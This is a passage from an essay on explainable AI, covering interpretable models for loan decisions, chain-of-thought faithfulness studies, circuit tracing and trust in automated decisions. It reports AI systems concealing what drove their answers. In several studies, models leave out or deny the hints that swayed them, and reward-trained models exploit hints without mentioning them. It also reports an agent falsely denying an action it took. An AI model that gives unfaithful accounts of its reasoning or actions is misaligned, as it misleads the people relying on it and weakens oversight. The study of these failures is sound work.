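For data in tables, recent results mostly support Rudin. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues, 2026) used health survey answers from 442,067 Americans to compare how well ten models identified people who had had a heart attack. After the researchers removed two questions that gave the answer away, all ten models scored between 0.8395 and 0.8440 on the same 0.5-to-1 measure. A readable model of Caruana's type scored 0.8430, and a neural network scored 0.8432. Removing the two questions lowered every score by about 0.05, roughly ten times the difference between the best and worst models.

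The same study's results on repairing readable models are less encouraging. The readable model detected 75% of the heart attacks among women and 89% of those among men. Deleting every term that involved sex reduced the average gap from 13 percentage points to 4, and some gap remained because other answers partly reveal a person's sex. Using different cutoff scores for men and women reduced the average gap to about 1 point, and this worked equally well for a black box. Reading the model helped the researchers see where the gap came from, but they could have closed it without doing so.

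Other comparisons also find small differences. *XNNTab* (2025) describes a neural network designed to be interpretable, which matched XGBoost, a strong black-box method, on two datasets and did slightly worse on another. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* compared 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets. Models like Caruana's were among the most accurate at predicting quantities. Methods that require very compact models took much longer to train, so making a model readable can take developers more time even when it doesn't reduce accuracy.

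A more serious difficulty is that many models classed as interpretable are hard to read. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, tested several on six datasets. On one about bicycle rentals, the typical error was 142 for a weighted sum, 100 for a model with one curve per feature, and 49 for a model that also had terms for pairs of features. But Koike found the shapes in the most accurate models so irregular that people could hardly compare them with what they knew about the subject. A version limited to 15 simple shapes had an error of 66, so accuracy fell on this task as the model became easier to read. On a diabetes dataset, however, even the weighted sum did almost as well as the best model.

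Rudin's case is weakest for images, sound and free text, where a single input such as a pixel means little by itself, unlike a table column labelled "debt". *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) reports that additive models compete well with neural networks on tables, especially small ones, but lose accuracy when the answer depends on combinations of many features. Recognising a tumour in a scan depends on such combinations. Rudin and others have built image classifiers that compare parts of a picture with typical parts from the training images. People can see which parts the classifier matched, but a neural network still computes how similar they are. For language models, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) argues that explanations added after ordinary training may succeed but come with no guarantee, and that developers should build interpretability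 into the training.

Decisions about loans, bail and welfare benefits, which feature in much of the ethical debate, are mostly based on data in tables. In these areas, an organisation that uses a model nobody can interpret should at least have to show that it tried an interpretable one. This requirement would be much harder to meet for a system that analyses X-rays.

### Matching methods to purposes

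Someone who wants to contest a decision needs to see the data behind it. In the earlier example, the bank counted an applicant's debt of 15,000 twice. The applicant couldn't detect this mistake from a letter stating that an income of 60,000 would have been enough, or from a SHAP explanation that compares them with someone who also owes 30,000. They would notice it immediately if the letter stated that a debt of 23,300 would have been enough, because they already owe less than that. The bank should therefore send the data it used along with any explanation. If it uses a readable model, applicants can also recalculate the score or object to the rule itself. To judge such an objection, they would need the bank's reasons for the rule, which no explanation method can supply.

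Counterfactuals are the best choice for people who want a different result next time, provided they describe realistic changes. Bilodeau and colleagues showed that SHAP values are a poor guide for this purpose. Even a correct counterfactual may no longer hold if, for example, a bank tells an applicant that paying off a debt would get the loan approved, then retrains its network before the debt is paid. The bank would have to promise to honour the counterfactual for a certain time to make it dependable.

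Comparing results across groups is usually better for finding bias than explaining individual decisions, as Wachter and colleagues acknowledge. The error rates that Cofone and Strandburg want published would serve this purpose. Explanations can add evidence about the cause of the bias. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' grades, and some of its counterfactuals for black students changed their race to white, which showed that race affected the predictions. But a counterfactual that doesn't mention race can't show that race was irrelevant. LIME is useful to developers looking for faults in their own models, as with the newsgroup posts, but an outside auditor has to consider that someone may have designed the model to mislead.

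None of the methods identifies who is responsible for a decision. They trace a loan refusal to income or debt, not to the manager who bought the network or the supplier who provided outdated records. An engineer can use them to find a fault, and the bank's documents may then show who caused it. A readable model makes it harder for the bank to claim nobody could have known the rule. If the bank uses SHAP instead, someone there chose the comparison that determined whether debt or income was given as the reason for the refusal, and a regulator can ask that person why they chose it.

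## Can a language model explain its own decisions?

LIME, SHAP and counterfactuals describe a model from the outside, mostly in numbers. Language models seemed to make such methods unnecessary. A bank could give a language model an applicant's payslips and bank statements, ask whether to grant the loan, and then ask why. The model would reply in sentences that a customer could read, and it would answer follow-up questions, as a loan officer does.

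Reasoning models also write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model asked for the perimeter of a right-angled triangle with short sides of 5 cm and 12 cm. The model may write that it needs the third side, that 5² + 12² = 169, that the square root of 169 is 13, and that the three sides add up to 30. Language models produce text in small pieces, each of which depends on everything before it, so writing the 13 can help the model to produce the 30. A chain of thought can therefore help to cause a decision, unlike a letter that the model writes afterwards.

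But the network may reach 30 by some other internal route and write the steps only because worked solutions in its training data look like that. Barez and colleagues describe cases where the steps contain a mistake but the answer is right. A model might calculate the third side as 16, then add up the sides using 13 and get the correct perimeter, instead of the 33 that its written steps would give.

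Barez and colleagues count a chain of thought as faithful if it includes every factor that was critical to the answer and correctly describes how these factors led to it. It doesn't have to list every calculation the model performed. They cite the philosopher Will Fleisher, who argues that a simplified model of a system can be enough to understand it. This standard suits a loan applicant, who wants only the main reasons for the decision.

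### Planting a reason

Researchers can't compare a chain of thought with the real causes of an answer, because they don't know what those are. So they plant one. They put the same multiple-choice question to a model twice, once with a hint that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint probably caused the switch, and the researchers check whether the chain of thought mentions it:

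share of faithful chains = switched answers whose chain mentions the hint ÷ all switched answers

Miles Turpin and colleagues published an early version of this test in 2023. They gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 solved examples in which the right answer was always in the same position. The models then often chose the answer in that position for a new question, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36%. Their explanations never mentioned the pattern and gave detailed reasons for the wrong answers. In another test, models gave answers that matched social stereotypes and justified them on other grounds.

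In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave two reasoning models six kinds of hint. The chain of thought mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where the hint had changed Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answer, and in 39% of those where it had changed DeepSeek-R1's. Chains of thought that left the hint out tended to be longer, so length and apparent care are poor signs that a chain of thought reflects how the model reached its answer.

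Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, repeated the test on 12 reasoning models with downloadable weights, the newest from early 2026. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and then with each of six hints, all pointing to a wrong answer. One hint, which only moved the wrong answer to the top of the list, rarely changed a model's answer. The other five changed 10,276 answers.

| What the hint told the model | Answers it changed | Share of chains that mention it |
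|---|---|---|
| It had chosen this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| Data attached to the question gives this as the answer | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automatic grading system expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Someone got this answer from the key without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% |

Overall, the models mentioned the hint in 69.7% of the chains, ranging from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Larger models did not do consistently better. These figures are much higher than those of Chen and colleagues, but they don't show that models have improved. The same model, DeepSeek-R1, scored 74.8% in this test and 39% in the earlier one, probably in part because Young's hints were more explicit and the standard for a mention was looser. A different way of judging the same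 chains raised the overall figure to 82.6%. The experiments show that models often leave out what changed their answers, but they can't show how often this happens in ordinary use, without planted hints.

A customer would normally see only the final answer, which is even less informative than the chain of thought. Young searched for keywords related to each hint and found them in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young thinks models suppress the information, though final answers are short and leave out most of the reasoning anyway. Either way, a bank that kept the chain of thought on file and sent the applicant only the final answer would be sending the less faithful account.

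Some answers deny an influence rather than just omitting it. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) mentions reasoning models that wrote "I don't see any hints in this question" when a hint had influenced their answer.

### Incomplete or false?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that a chain of thought can be incomplete without being false. Any short account in words has to omit most of what happens in a network. They ran the hint test on three small models, and at least 80% of the chains failed it. They then replaced each of these chains with three dots. If the answer changed, the chain must have contributed to the original answer, even without mentioning the hint. The answer changed for more than 20% of the chains in many of their comparisons, and for 60% in one.

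Zaman and Srivastava also asked each question many times. When the hint was a professor's opinion, one model had a nearly 90% chance of mentioning it at least once in 16 attempts, while the other two stayed below 50%. When the hint was in the question's formatting or attached data, extra attempts hardly raised the chance of a mention. They conclude that failing to mention a hint doesn't by itself prove a chain of thought unfaithful.

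That is a fair criticism of the test, but an applicant gets one letter, not sixteen. If that letter leaves out the deciding factor, it doesn't help the applicant that researchers would call it incomplete rather than unfaithful.

The reliability of a chain of thought also depends on whether the model needs it. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites research in which chains of thought tended to be faithful when the model needed them to do the task, and other research in which models kept writing reasoning long after their answer was fixed. A model may need written steps for a hard mathematical problem, but it can probably approve or reject a loan application without them. The decisions that worry ethicists may therefore be among those for which a chain of thought is least reliable.

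Newer models also need written reasoning less. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has also reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

### How a model adds 36 and 59

Researchers can sometimes trace a model's calculations instead of relying on what it writes. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) did this with Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. A single neuron in a language model often responds to several unrelated things, so they trained a more readable model to imitate the original. In place of neurons, it has 30 million "features", many of which respond to something recognisable, such as Texas or a number ending in 6. For each prompt, they drew a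 graph of how the features influenced one another and the output.

A graph of an imitation might be wrong about the original model, so the researchers changed the original's internal values and checked whether its output changed as they expected from the graph. When they asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph led from Dallas to Texas to Austin. They then replaced the internal values for Texas with those for California, and the model answered Sacramento.

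For 36 + 59, the graph showed two parallel paths. One estimated that the sum was near 92. The other worked out only the last digit, using a memorised rule that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it wrote that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens, which is the method children learn at school.

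Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary of this research, suggests that the difference may arise because the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations that people wrote, but had to find its own way of doing them internally. If so, a model that refused a loan might cite income and debt because loan officers' letters usually do, whether or not those factors decided the case.

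The school method is still a good reason to believe that the answer is 95, because anyone can use it to check. A justification that readers can verify is useful even if it had nothing to do with how the model reached the answer. A loan applicant can't verify the reason given in a refusal letter, because the letter doesn't contain enough to work out whether a debt of 30,000 makes default likely.

In another experiment, the researchers gave the model a problem that involved multiplying the cosine of 23,423 by 5, and told it that someone had worked out the answer by hand and got 4. The model wrote that the cosine was 0.8 and arrived at 4. According to the graph, it had got the 0.8 by dividing 4 by 5. Without a hint, it produced a number and wrote that it had calculated it, but the researchers could find no trace of a calculation. Anthropic compares this to what the philosopher Harry Frankfurt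 called bullshitting, which means making a statement without caring whether it is true. Frankfurt was writing about people, but the comparison is useful because bullshitting doesn't require an intention to deceive. The reasons given in a refusal letter can likewise be unrelated to the real ones even if nobody meant to hide them.

### What tracing can explain so far

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues got satisfying results for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then their graphs covered only a small part of the model's calculation. In the cosine example, the graph showed that the model had used the number 4 but not why it had attended to it. According to Anthropic, understanding a graph took a few hours of human effort for a prompt of only tens of words, while a loan file with bank statements might contain thousands.

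Since then, some of the largest laboratories have become less ambitious about explaining models fully. Lindsey writes that Anthropic's team once aimed to understand neural networks completely, but now focuses more on research that could help with safety within about 18 months. Google DeepMind's team announced a similar change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* in December 2025.

*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) explains one obstacle to reading a network like a computer program. Even after researchers break a network down into understandable parts, some connections between them look important but do nothing useful, or even make the output worse. These connections are a by-product of fitting many functions into limited space. Turner and colleagues studied them in a single-layer model, far smaller than any a bank would use.

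Researchers at Goodfire, an interpretability company, are more hopeful. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues, as a working hypothesis, that the field misread its early evidence and that people can now understand most individual neurons, even in very large models. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) support this in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, where they find that neurons have short descriptions and behave predictably. If Cammarata is right, this would remove much of the difficulty, but not all of it. Both hidden neurons in the small loan network have a plain meaning, but the clerk still has to work out how they combine for each applicant.

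Anthropic has also tried to translate a model's internal numerical values directly into sentences. In *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), one copy of a model turns the values into a description, and another copy tries to reconstruct the values from the description alone. Training rewards descriptions that make the reconstruction accurate. The researchers tested the method on a model they had given a hidden motive. Auditors who used it found the motive in 12% to 15% of attempts, compared with less than 3% for auditors without it. But these descriptions can also be unfaithful, and they sometimes include plainly false details, such as phrases that never appeared in the conversation. Anthropic therefore looks for recurring themes and tries to confirm them by other means.

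### Testing a stated reason

For a single decision, changing the input is often more informative than looking inside the model. *Position* (2026), a paper on consistency in language models, describes a test that changes the factor the chain of thought presents as decisive. Suppose the model writes that the applicant's debt was too high. The bank lowers the debt in the file, changes nothing else and runs the model again, preferably many times, because a language model can give different answers to the same question. If the model still refuses the loan, the debt was not the deciding factor. The bank should also change details the model did not mention, such as the applicant's postcode, and see whether the decision changes.

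In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) automated this kind of investigation. In one case, Google's model Gemma 3 misdescribed a short piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts. The code used the names "max" and "min" for two numbers, but the one called "max" did not set the maximum. When the investigating program renamed them "a" and "b", the model made the mistake only once in 30 attempts. A complete investigation cost one or two dollars, far less than an applicant can lose by being refused a loan.

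They also checked whether three tools for reading a model's internal values, including the one that produces descriptions in words, could replace such experiments. They showed another language model a conversation and asked it to predict whether a certain change to the prompt would alter the response. Access to the tools did not improve its predictions. The descriptions usually mentioned both the factor and the behaviour, but they stated the causal link, which is what an applicant wants to know, in only 0.6% of the cases where it existed.

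Training helped more. Karvonen and colleagues used the results of thousands of experiments to train models to predict how changes to a prompt would affect their own responses. The models improved even on kinds of prompts that weren't in the training. Training them to explain their behaviour in their own words gave mixed results. A bank with access to the model doesn't need these predictions, because it can change the prompt and see how the response changes.

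### Is a false reason worse than none?

If a bank refuses a loan without giving a reason, the applicant knows to ask for one, but a clear, plausible and false reason is likely to stop them asking. They may spend a year paying off a debt that didn't affect the decision, and they won't complain about discrimination if nothing in the letter looks suspicious. The bank's staff may also fail to look for a fault that the letter explains away. Tran (2026) warns in *Brokerage in the Black Box*, a paper mainly about international politics, that explanations can make an opaque system look legitimate. Language models make this easier because they can write a polite, individual letter to every applicant at almost no cost.

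A false reason still gives the applicant a statement to hold the bank to, unlike a refusal with no explanation. The letter may also expose an error in the bank's records. If the bank promises in the letter that a lower debt would be enough, and a regulator enforces that promise, the reason becomes true for the applicant's next application. But these benefits depend on the applicant seeing the data and on someone having the power to enforce what the letter states. Without those conditions, an unfaithful explanation is usually worse than none for anyone who acts on it.

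The European Court of Justice requires companies to explain the procedure they actually applied, and American lenders must give the specific reasons that affected their decisions. A bank that asks a language model why it refused someone has to test the model's answer to meet either requirement.

The bank could also use the language model without letting it make the decision. Qing Lyu and colleagues proposed a method in which a language model translates a question into a short computer program, and running the program produces the answer. Young notes that this guarantees the steps are faithful to how the answer was produced, but that it doesn't work for open-ended questions. Lending is well suited to a similar arrangement. The language model could extract the applicant's income and debt from payslips and statements, and the bank could then apply a published formula, such as income minus twice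 the debt. The model might still misread a payslip, but the bank could print the figures in the letter so that the applicant could see the mistake.

### Agents that take many steps

This arrangement is harder to use with an agent, a language model that can also take actions such as searching the web, sending emails and filling in forms. It chooses each step based on the previous ones. Suppose someone asks an agent to find them a loan. It compares twelve lenders, sends bank statements to three and accepts an offer. If the customer asks why it chose that lender, the true answer might be that a cheaper lender's website failed to load at the fourth step. The agent is unlikely to mention this in its final message.

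The more steps an agent takes, the less likely its whole account is to be faithful. If the stated reason for each step has a 95% chance of being faithful, and the errors are independent, the chance that all 20 reasons for a 20-step task are faithful is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. These figures are invented, and in practice one mistake may lead to others, but a standard that seems high for a single answer can be too low for an agent.

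An agent's actions leave evidence that a single answer doesn't. Ordinary software can record every page the agent opens and every message it sends, without relying on anything the model writes. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that one of its agents had falsely denied an action it had taken. People can detect such a false denial only if they have a separate record. A record shows what the agent did but not why. The customer's statements may have gone to a dubious lender because the customer's request was vague, or because the lender's website contained instructions for agents to send them. If the record includes what the agent saw, someone can test this by removing those instructions and rerunning the agent from that step.

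The chain of thought can still help people supervise an agent. If it contains a plan to skip a required check, that is a good reason to stop the agent, even if the text doesn't fully describe the calculation. The absence of such a plan is much weaker evidence that the agent will do the check. When Chen and colleagues rewarded models during training for answers that a hint gave away, the models learned to use the hint but mentioned it less than 2% of the time. The chain of thought is less useful to a customer who wants to know why the agent acted, because the customer needs the text to be accurate in general.

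Organisations are still responsible for the choices they make about the agents they supply. Cofone and Strandburg apply their test for secrecy to language models and agents as well as to credit scores, because in each case an organisation could use opacity to avoid answering for its own choices. The company behind the loan-finding agent decided which actions the agent may take, which of them need the customer's approval and what the record contains. It could make the agent name the lender and ask for approval before sending the customer's bank statements, so that the customer could refuse, whereas an explanation given afterwards would come too late.

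## Does trust in automated decisions depend on explanation?

A customer who uses an agent to look for a loan has to decide how much to rely on it before knowing how well it will perform. Loan officers face the same decision about the bank's neural network, as do applicants who have to accept its results. Many people hope that explanations will help. Visser, Peters and colleagues (2025), in *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI*, note that work on explanation methods has often led to the assumption that people will trust explainable systems more. That assumption doesn't address whether the systems would deserve more trust.

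### Trust and reliance

People can rely on a system, by acting on its output, without trusting it. A loan officer whose manager requires staff to follow the network's output relies on it, whatever the officer thinks of it. Trust is also an attitude, and Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, collects five features of it from the philosophical literature. People who trust someone to do something are confident that person will do it, believe them competent, are vulnerable if they fail, may feel betrayed if they do, and expect them to act out of goodwill or because they ought to.

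People may be disappointed when a lift breaks down, but they feel betrayed when a friend gives away a secret. Ryan also borrows the philosopher Nancy Potter's example of a sexist employer who treats women well only because he fears legal sanctions. His employees can rely on him while the threat lasts, but they have no reason to trust him.

On this account, nobody can trust a neural network, even if its outputs are explained, because the network has no goodwill and nobody can hold it responsible. *Limits of Trust in Medical AI* reaches the same conclusion about medicine. Ryan thinks people can still trust the developers and organisations behind a system. The European Commission's expert group on AI wanted the technology itself to be trustworthy as well, and Ryan objects that this draws attention away from the companies that should be held responsible for it.

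The philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh has argued that people can have a "quasi-trust" in machines that seem to them like social partners, whatever the machines can actually do. Ryan calls this misplaced trust. The disagreement is partly about what "trust" means, since a driver can trust her brakes without imagining that they wish her well. Whether it is reasonable to rely on an output is also a separate question from whether the organisation using the system deserves trust. A bank may use an accurate network to find customers it can overcharge, or it may mean well but have bought an inaccurate one.

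Trust is warranted if its object deserves it. Onora O'Neill, whom Ryan quotes, points out that people often trust deceivers and often fail to trust those who deserve it. A survey that finds growing trust in AI is therefore not evidence that the trust is warranted. Experimenters mostly use the word "trust" more loosely than Ryan does, to mean people's confidence in a system, which they measure by asking for ratings.

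### Is a good record enough?

Even if trust is the wrong word, opacity might make it unreasonable to rely on a network. The argument is that people need grounds for believing an output, that only the steps leading to it can provide them, and that nobody can follow the steps of a large network. *The Ethics of Deep Learning AI and the Epistemic Opacity Dilemma*, a post on the Blog of the APA, quotes the computer scientist Judea Pearl on a practical problem. He says that deep learning gives the right results most of the time, but when it doesn't, nobody knows whether the fault is in the program, the method or a changed environment.

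Durán and Formanek (2018) argue in *Grounds for trust* that people can have good reason to trust a computer's result without knowing the steps that produced it. Otherwise, scientists would have no reason to believe most computer simulations, which involve far more calculations than a human can check. Their view, computational reliabilism, adapts Alvin Goldman's theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. Goldman compares such a process to a reliable espresso machine. A customer who gets a good cup from it is more likely to get another tomorrow than a customer who gets a good cup by luck from a bad machine, and neither has to know how the machine works.

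Durán and Formanek describe four kinds of evidence that a simulation is reliable:

- Researchers can verify that the program solves its equations correctly, and validate its results against measurements.
- They can check whether differently built models agree. Marco Ajelli and colleagues ran two very different simulations of an epidemic in Italy, which agreed closely on when it would peak, although one put the share of people affected 5 to 10% higher.
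- They can look at how well the same techniques have worked before.
- They can ask experts, whose judgement is fairly weak evidence on its own.

Goldman requires only that the process actually be reliable. Durán and Formanek also expect researchers to have reasons to trust their tests. Durán and Formanek admit that they can't say where this chain of reasons ends, or measure how much reliability each kind of evidence adds.

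The theory applies better to simulations than to neural networks. A simulated epidemic follows equations that scientists chose and can defend, so they can check the program against those equations. A neural network that assesses loan applications has only weights fitted to data on past borrowers. In a 2025 chapter, Durán extends the theory to machine learning and insists that high accuracy isn't enough.

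The chapter's example is a network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained in 2016 on more than 1,850 identity photographs to tell people who were wanted or convicted of crimes from people who weren't. It scored 0.954 on the same 0.5-to-1 measure as the pneumonia models. When they retrained it with random labels, its accuracy fell to about chance, so it had evidently found some real pattern in the original photographs. Durán still denies that this could justify believing that a person is a criminal. Facial features alone are no grounds for such a belief, and researchers can produce high scores by selecting the data and adjusting the settings.

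Transparency could have helped here by providing evidence against the network's results, although Durán thinks it would not have helped much, because a network's workings can't show that its results are reliable. Carl Bergstrom and Jevin West suspected that the network had simply learned to recognise a slight smile, which was more common in the photographs of non-criminals. An explanation that highlighted the corners of the mouth would have supported their suspicion, just as LIME revealed the newsgroup classifier's reliance on headers. Explanations can therefore be part of the evidence about whether a system is reliable, so reliabilists have no reason to do without them.

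A more general difficulty is that every system has many records. Earl Conee and Richard Feldman called this the generality problem in 1998, because any process belongs to several types, each of which may have a different success rate. The bank in the earlier invented example decided correctly about 81% of the applicants in both groups, but its refusals were less reliable than that:

| Invented figures | Group A | Group B |
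|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions, out of all decisions | 810 of 1,000 (81%) | 810 of 1,000 (81%) |
| Correct decisions, out of loans granted | 630 of 750 (84%) | 525 of 540 (97%) |
| Correct decisions, out of refusals | 180 of 250 (72%) | 285 of 460 (62%) |

The bank has excellent grounds for relying on the network when it approves someone in Group B. The overall record is accurate, but it is of little use to an applicant from that group who is refused. That applicant has much weaker grounds for accepting the decision, since 38% of such refusals are wrong.

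Records also go out of date, so London's argument for well-tested but unexplained treatments depends on continued monitoring. If a recession changes who can repay, the bank may notice only after months of defaults, and it would then have the problem Pearl describes, of not knowing what to fix.

### Outputs that people can check

Some outputs deserve belief even if the system that produced them has no track record. If an unknown network outputs 83 × 97 as a factorization of 8,051, anyone can check the answer by multiplying. It doesn't matter how the network found the numbers or whether its other answers are nonsense.

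AI produced much more impressive examples in 2026. The AI model Fable helped to find a three-dimensional counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing claim about sets of polynomial formulas. According to the conjecture, if a quantity called the Jacobian determinant, calculated from the formulas, is a nonzero constant, then the formulas can be run backwards to recover the inputs from the outputs. Terence Tao notes in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026) that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify, although a brute-force search would have been very unlikely to find it. To verify such a counterexample, a mathematician can calculate the determinant and then show that two different inputs give the same output.

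Long proofs are harder to check by hand, but computers can help. In December 2026, Anthropic's model Claude settled the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about infinite-dimensional spaces. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, December 2026) reports that the company's researchers confirmed the argument and that a formal version passed computer proof checkers.

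A proof checker such as Lean requires a proof in which every step is explicit. Its small core program checks that each step follows by fixed rules from the axioms, definitions and earlier results, and rejects the proof if any step fails. Mathematicians can therefore believe a theorem without knowing why the model that produced the proof tried this argument or how many bad ones it tried first. They still have to make sure that the formal statement means what they think it means, because the checker would accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem. They also have to rely on the checker, but its core is short enough for experts to inspect, and they can run the proof through another checker.

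Mathematicians want to understand a result as well as believe it. In September 2026 Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal complained in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* that solving famous problems is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding. So they want explanations even when they don't doubt the result.

People can also check a system's output independently outside mathematics. Wood and Rebera imagine an opaque system that flags an unarmed person as a threat to security staff. Someone looks at the video, sees that the person isn't carrying a weapon, and prevents a tragedy without finding out why the system made the mistake.

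A loan officer can't see an applicant's next five years, a judge setting bail can't look up whether the defendant will return to court, and an employer can't watch an applicant do the job before hiring them. Even a perfect forecast wouldn't settle whether the decision was fair, and people don't agree on fairness the way mathematicians agree on the rules of proof.

When a decision is made, people can check only parts of it. A loan officer can compare the applicant's debt with the bank statements, or notice that the network has given weight to something irrelevant. An explanation may help by showing where to look, but even an accurate account of how the network made a forecast doesn't show that the forecast is true.

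### Three effects that studies often merge

Researchers have usually hoped that explanations would increase trust, help people trust the right outputs and improve decisions. Haque, Islam and Mikalef (2022), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) from a user perspective*, reviewed 58 studies and grouped the effects of explanations under trust, transparency, understandability, usability and fairness. People could rate a system highly on all five even if it led them to worse decisions.

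Suppose a loan officer reviews 100 applications, and the network's recommendation is right for 80 of them. The officer either follows each recommendation or does the opposite. The table compares the officer's decisions without explanations, with persuasive explanations, and with explanations that help the officer identify the network's mistakes.

| Invented figures | No explanations | Persuasive explanations | Helpful explanations |
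|---|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations followed, out of 80 | 60 | 76 | 68 |
| Wrong recommendations followed, out of 20 | 10 | 19 | 4 |
| All recommendations followed | 70 | 95 | 72 |
| Correct final decisions | 70 | 77 | 84 |

The persuasive explanations make the officer rely on the network much more, and they improve decisions only because the network is better than the officer. The officer now follows 95% of the network's recommendations, whether they are right or wrong. The bank would have got 80 correct decisions by using the network alone. The helpful explanations lead to the best decisions, although they barely change how often the officer follows the network.

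If the network deteriorates, the difference becomes much larger. Suppose a fault in the bank's data leaves only 40 of the 100 recommendations right, and the officer still follows right and wrong ones at the same rates as before. The officer would make 60 correct decisions without explanations, 41 with the persuasive ones and 82 with the helpful ones.

A researcher who measured only trust would choose the most persuasive explanations, even if they led people to follow wrong advice. Measuring only accuracy can also miss this danger when the system is usually right. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (2024) acknowledges as a limitation that it included only cases in which the AI's advice was correct. Anything that made people follow the advice more often would have improved their accuracy in that study, whether or not it helped them recognise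 good advice.

### Do explanations increase trust?

On average, people trust a system more when it is more explainable. A meta-analysis of 90 studies found a statistically significant but moderate positive correlation between the two. The type of explanation can also affect trust. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026) describes an experiment in which 118 people without medical expertise saw one of three kinds of explanation, and those who saw counterfactual images were more trusting and more satisfied than those who saw LIME or another highlighting method.

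In seven studies with 2,475 participants, Anne-Marie Nussberger and colleagues (2022) found that people valued interpretability across many uses of AI, most of all where the stakes were high or resources scarce. But when participants had to choose between interpretability and accuracy, they prioritized accuracy, especially in those situations. This makes it hard to argue that the public would reject any system it can't understand. However, making this choice requires knowing how accurate each system is, and someone who has just received a refusal letter usually doesn't know that. People's preferences are also poor evidence of what makes it reasonable to rely on a system.

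Ratings of trust don't reliably predict what people do, either. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments, with 3,800 participants in total, in which members of the public estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model. The model was a weighted sum of either two or eight features of the apartment. All participants saw the same predictions, but only some saw the weights.

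In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the weights of the two-feature model could predict its estimates better than anyone else. They were also more confident in the model, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, than people who saw the eight-feature model as a black box. But they did not follow its estimates more closely. On ordinary apartments, participants would have done better if they had copied the model's estimates instead of adjusting them.

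### Do explanations help people notice mistakes?

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues also included two strange apartments. One had a single bedroom and three bathrooms, and the model's estimate was far too high because it added $350,000 for every bathroom. Participants who could see the model's weights had the information they needed to spot the mistake, but they corrected the estimate less than those who couldn't. The researchers found the same result when they repeated the experiment with lower prices.

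The likely reason is that the weights gave people too much to look at. In the last experiment, when the researchers told some participants that the apartment had an unusual layout, the disadvantage of seeing the weights nearly disappeared. People who saw the weights also corrected mistakes better in an experiment where they had to write down their own estimate before seeing the model. These participants were amateurs working online for a few dollars, so professionals might have paid closer attention.

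In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested 457 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. In 2022 and early 2023, the participants read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays, and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. They assessed two patients without AI and six with an AI model's predictions. For three of those six, the researchers had deliberately given the model a systematic bias. About half of the participants also saw an image that highlighted what the model had used.

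| AI support | Change from the clinicians' accuracy alone (73.0%) |
|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points |
| Standard model with explanations | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with explanations | −9.1 points |

With the biased model, explanations reduced the harm by about 2.3 points, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The true effect could plausibly be anywhere from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2, so a modest benefit remains possible, but even a gain of 7.2 points would not undo the harm. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, some of the images clearly highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. Most of the harm remained even though clinicians could see these signs of a fault.

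In 2021, Gagan Bansal and colleagues found a similar pattern among people who judged product reviews and answered questions from a law school admission test. Explanations made them more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong.

*Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals' comprehension* (2025), a study of how ordinary people understand radiology reports, describes an exception. Some participants first gave a wrong answer, then saw an AI answer that was also wrong, and the explanation for it shifted their judgement towards the correct one. Evidently, a bad explanation can make people reconsider if they can recognise that it is bad.

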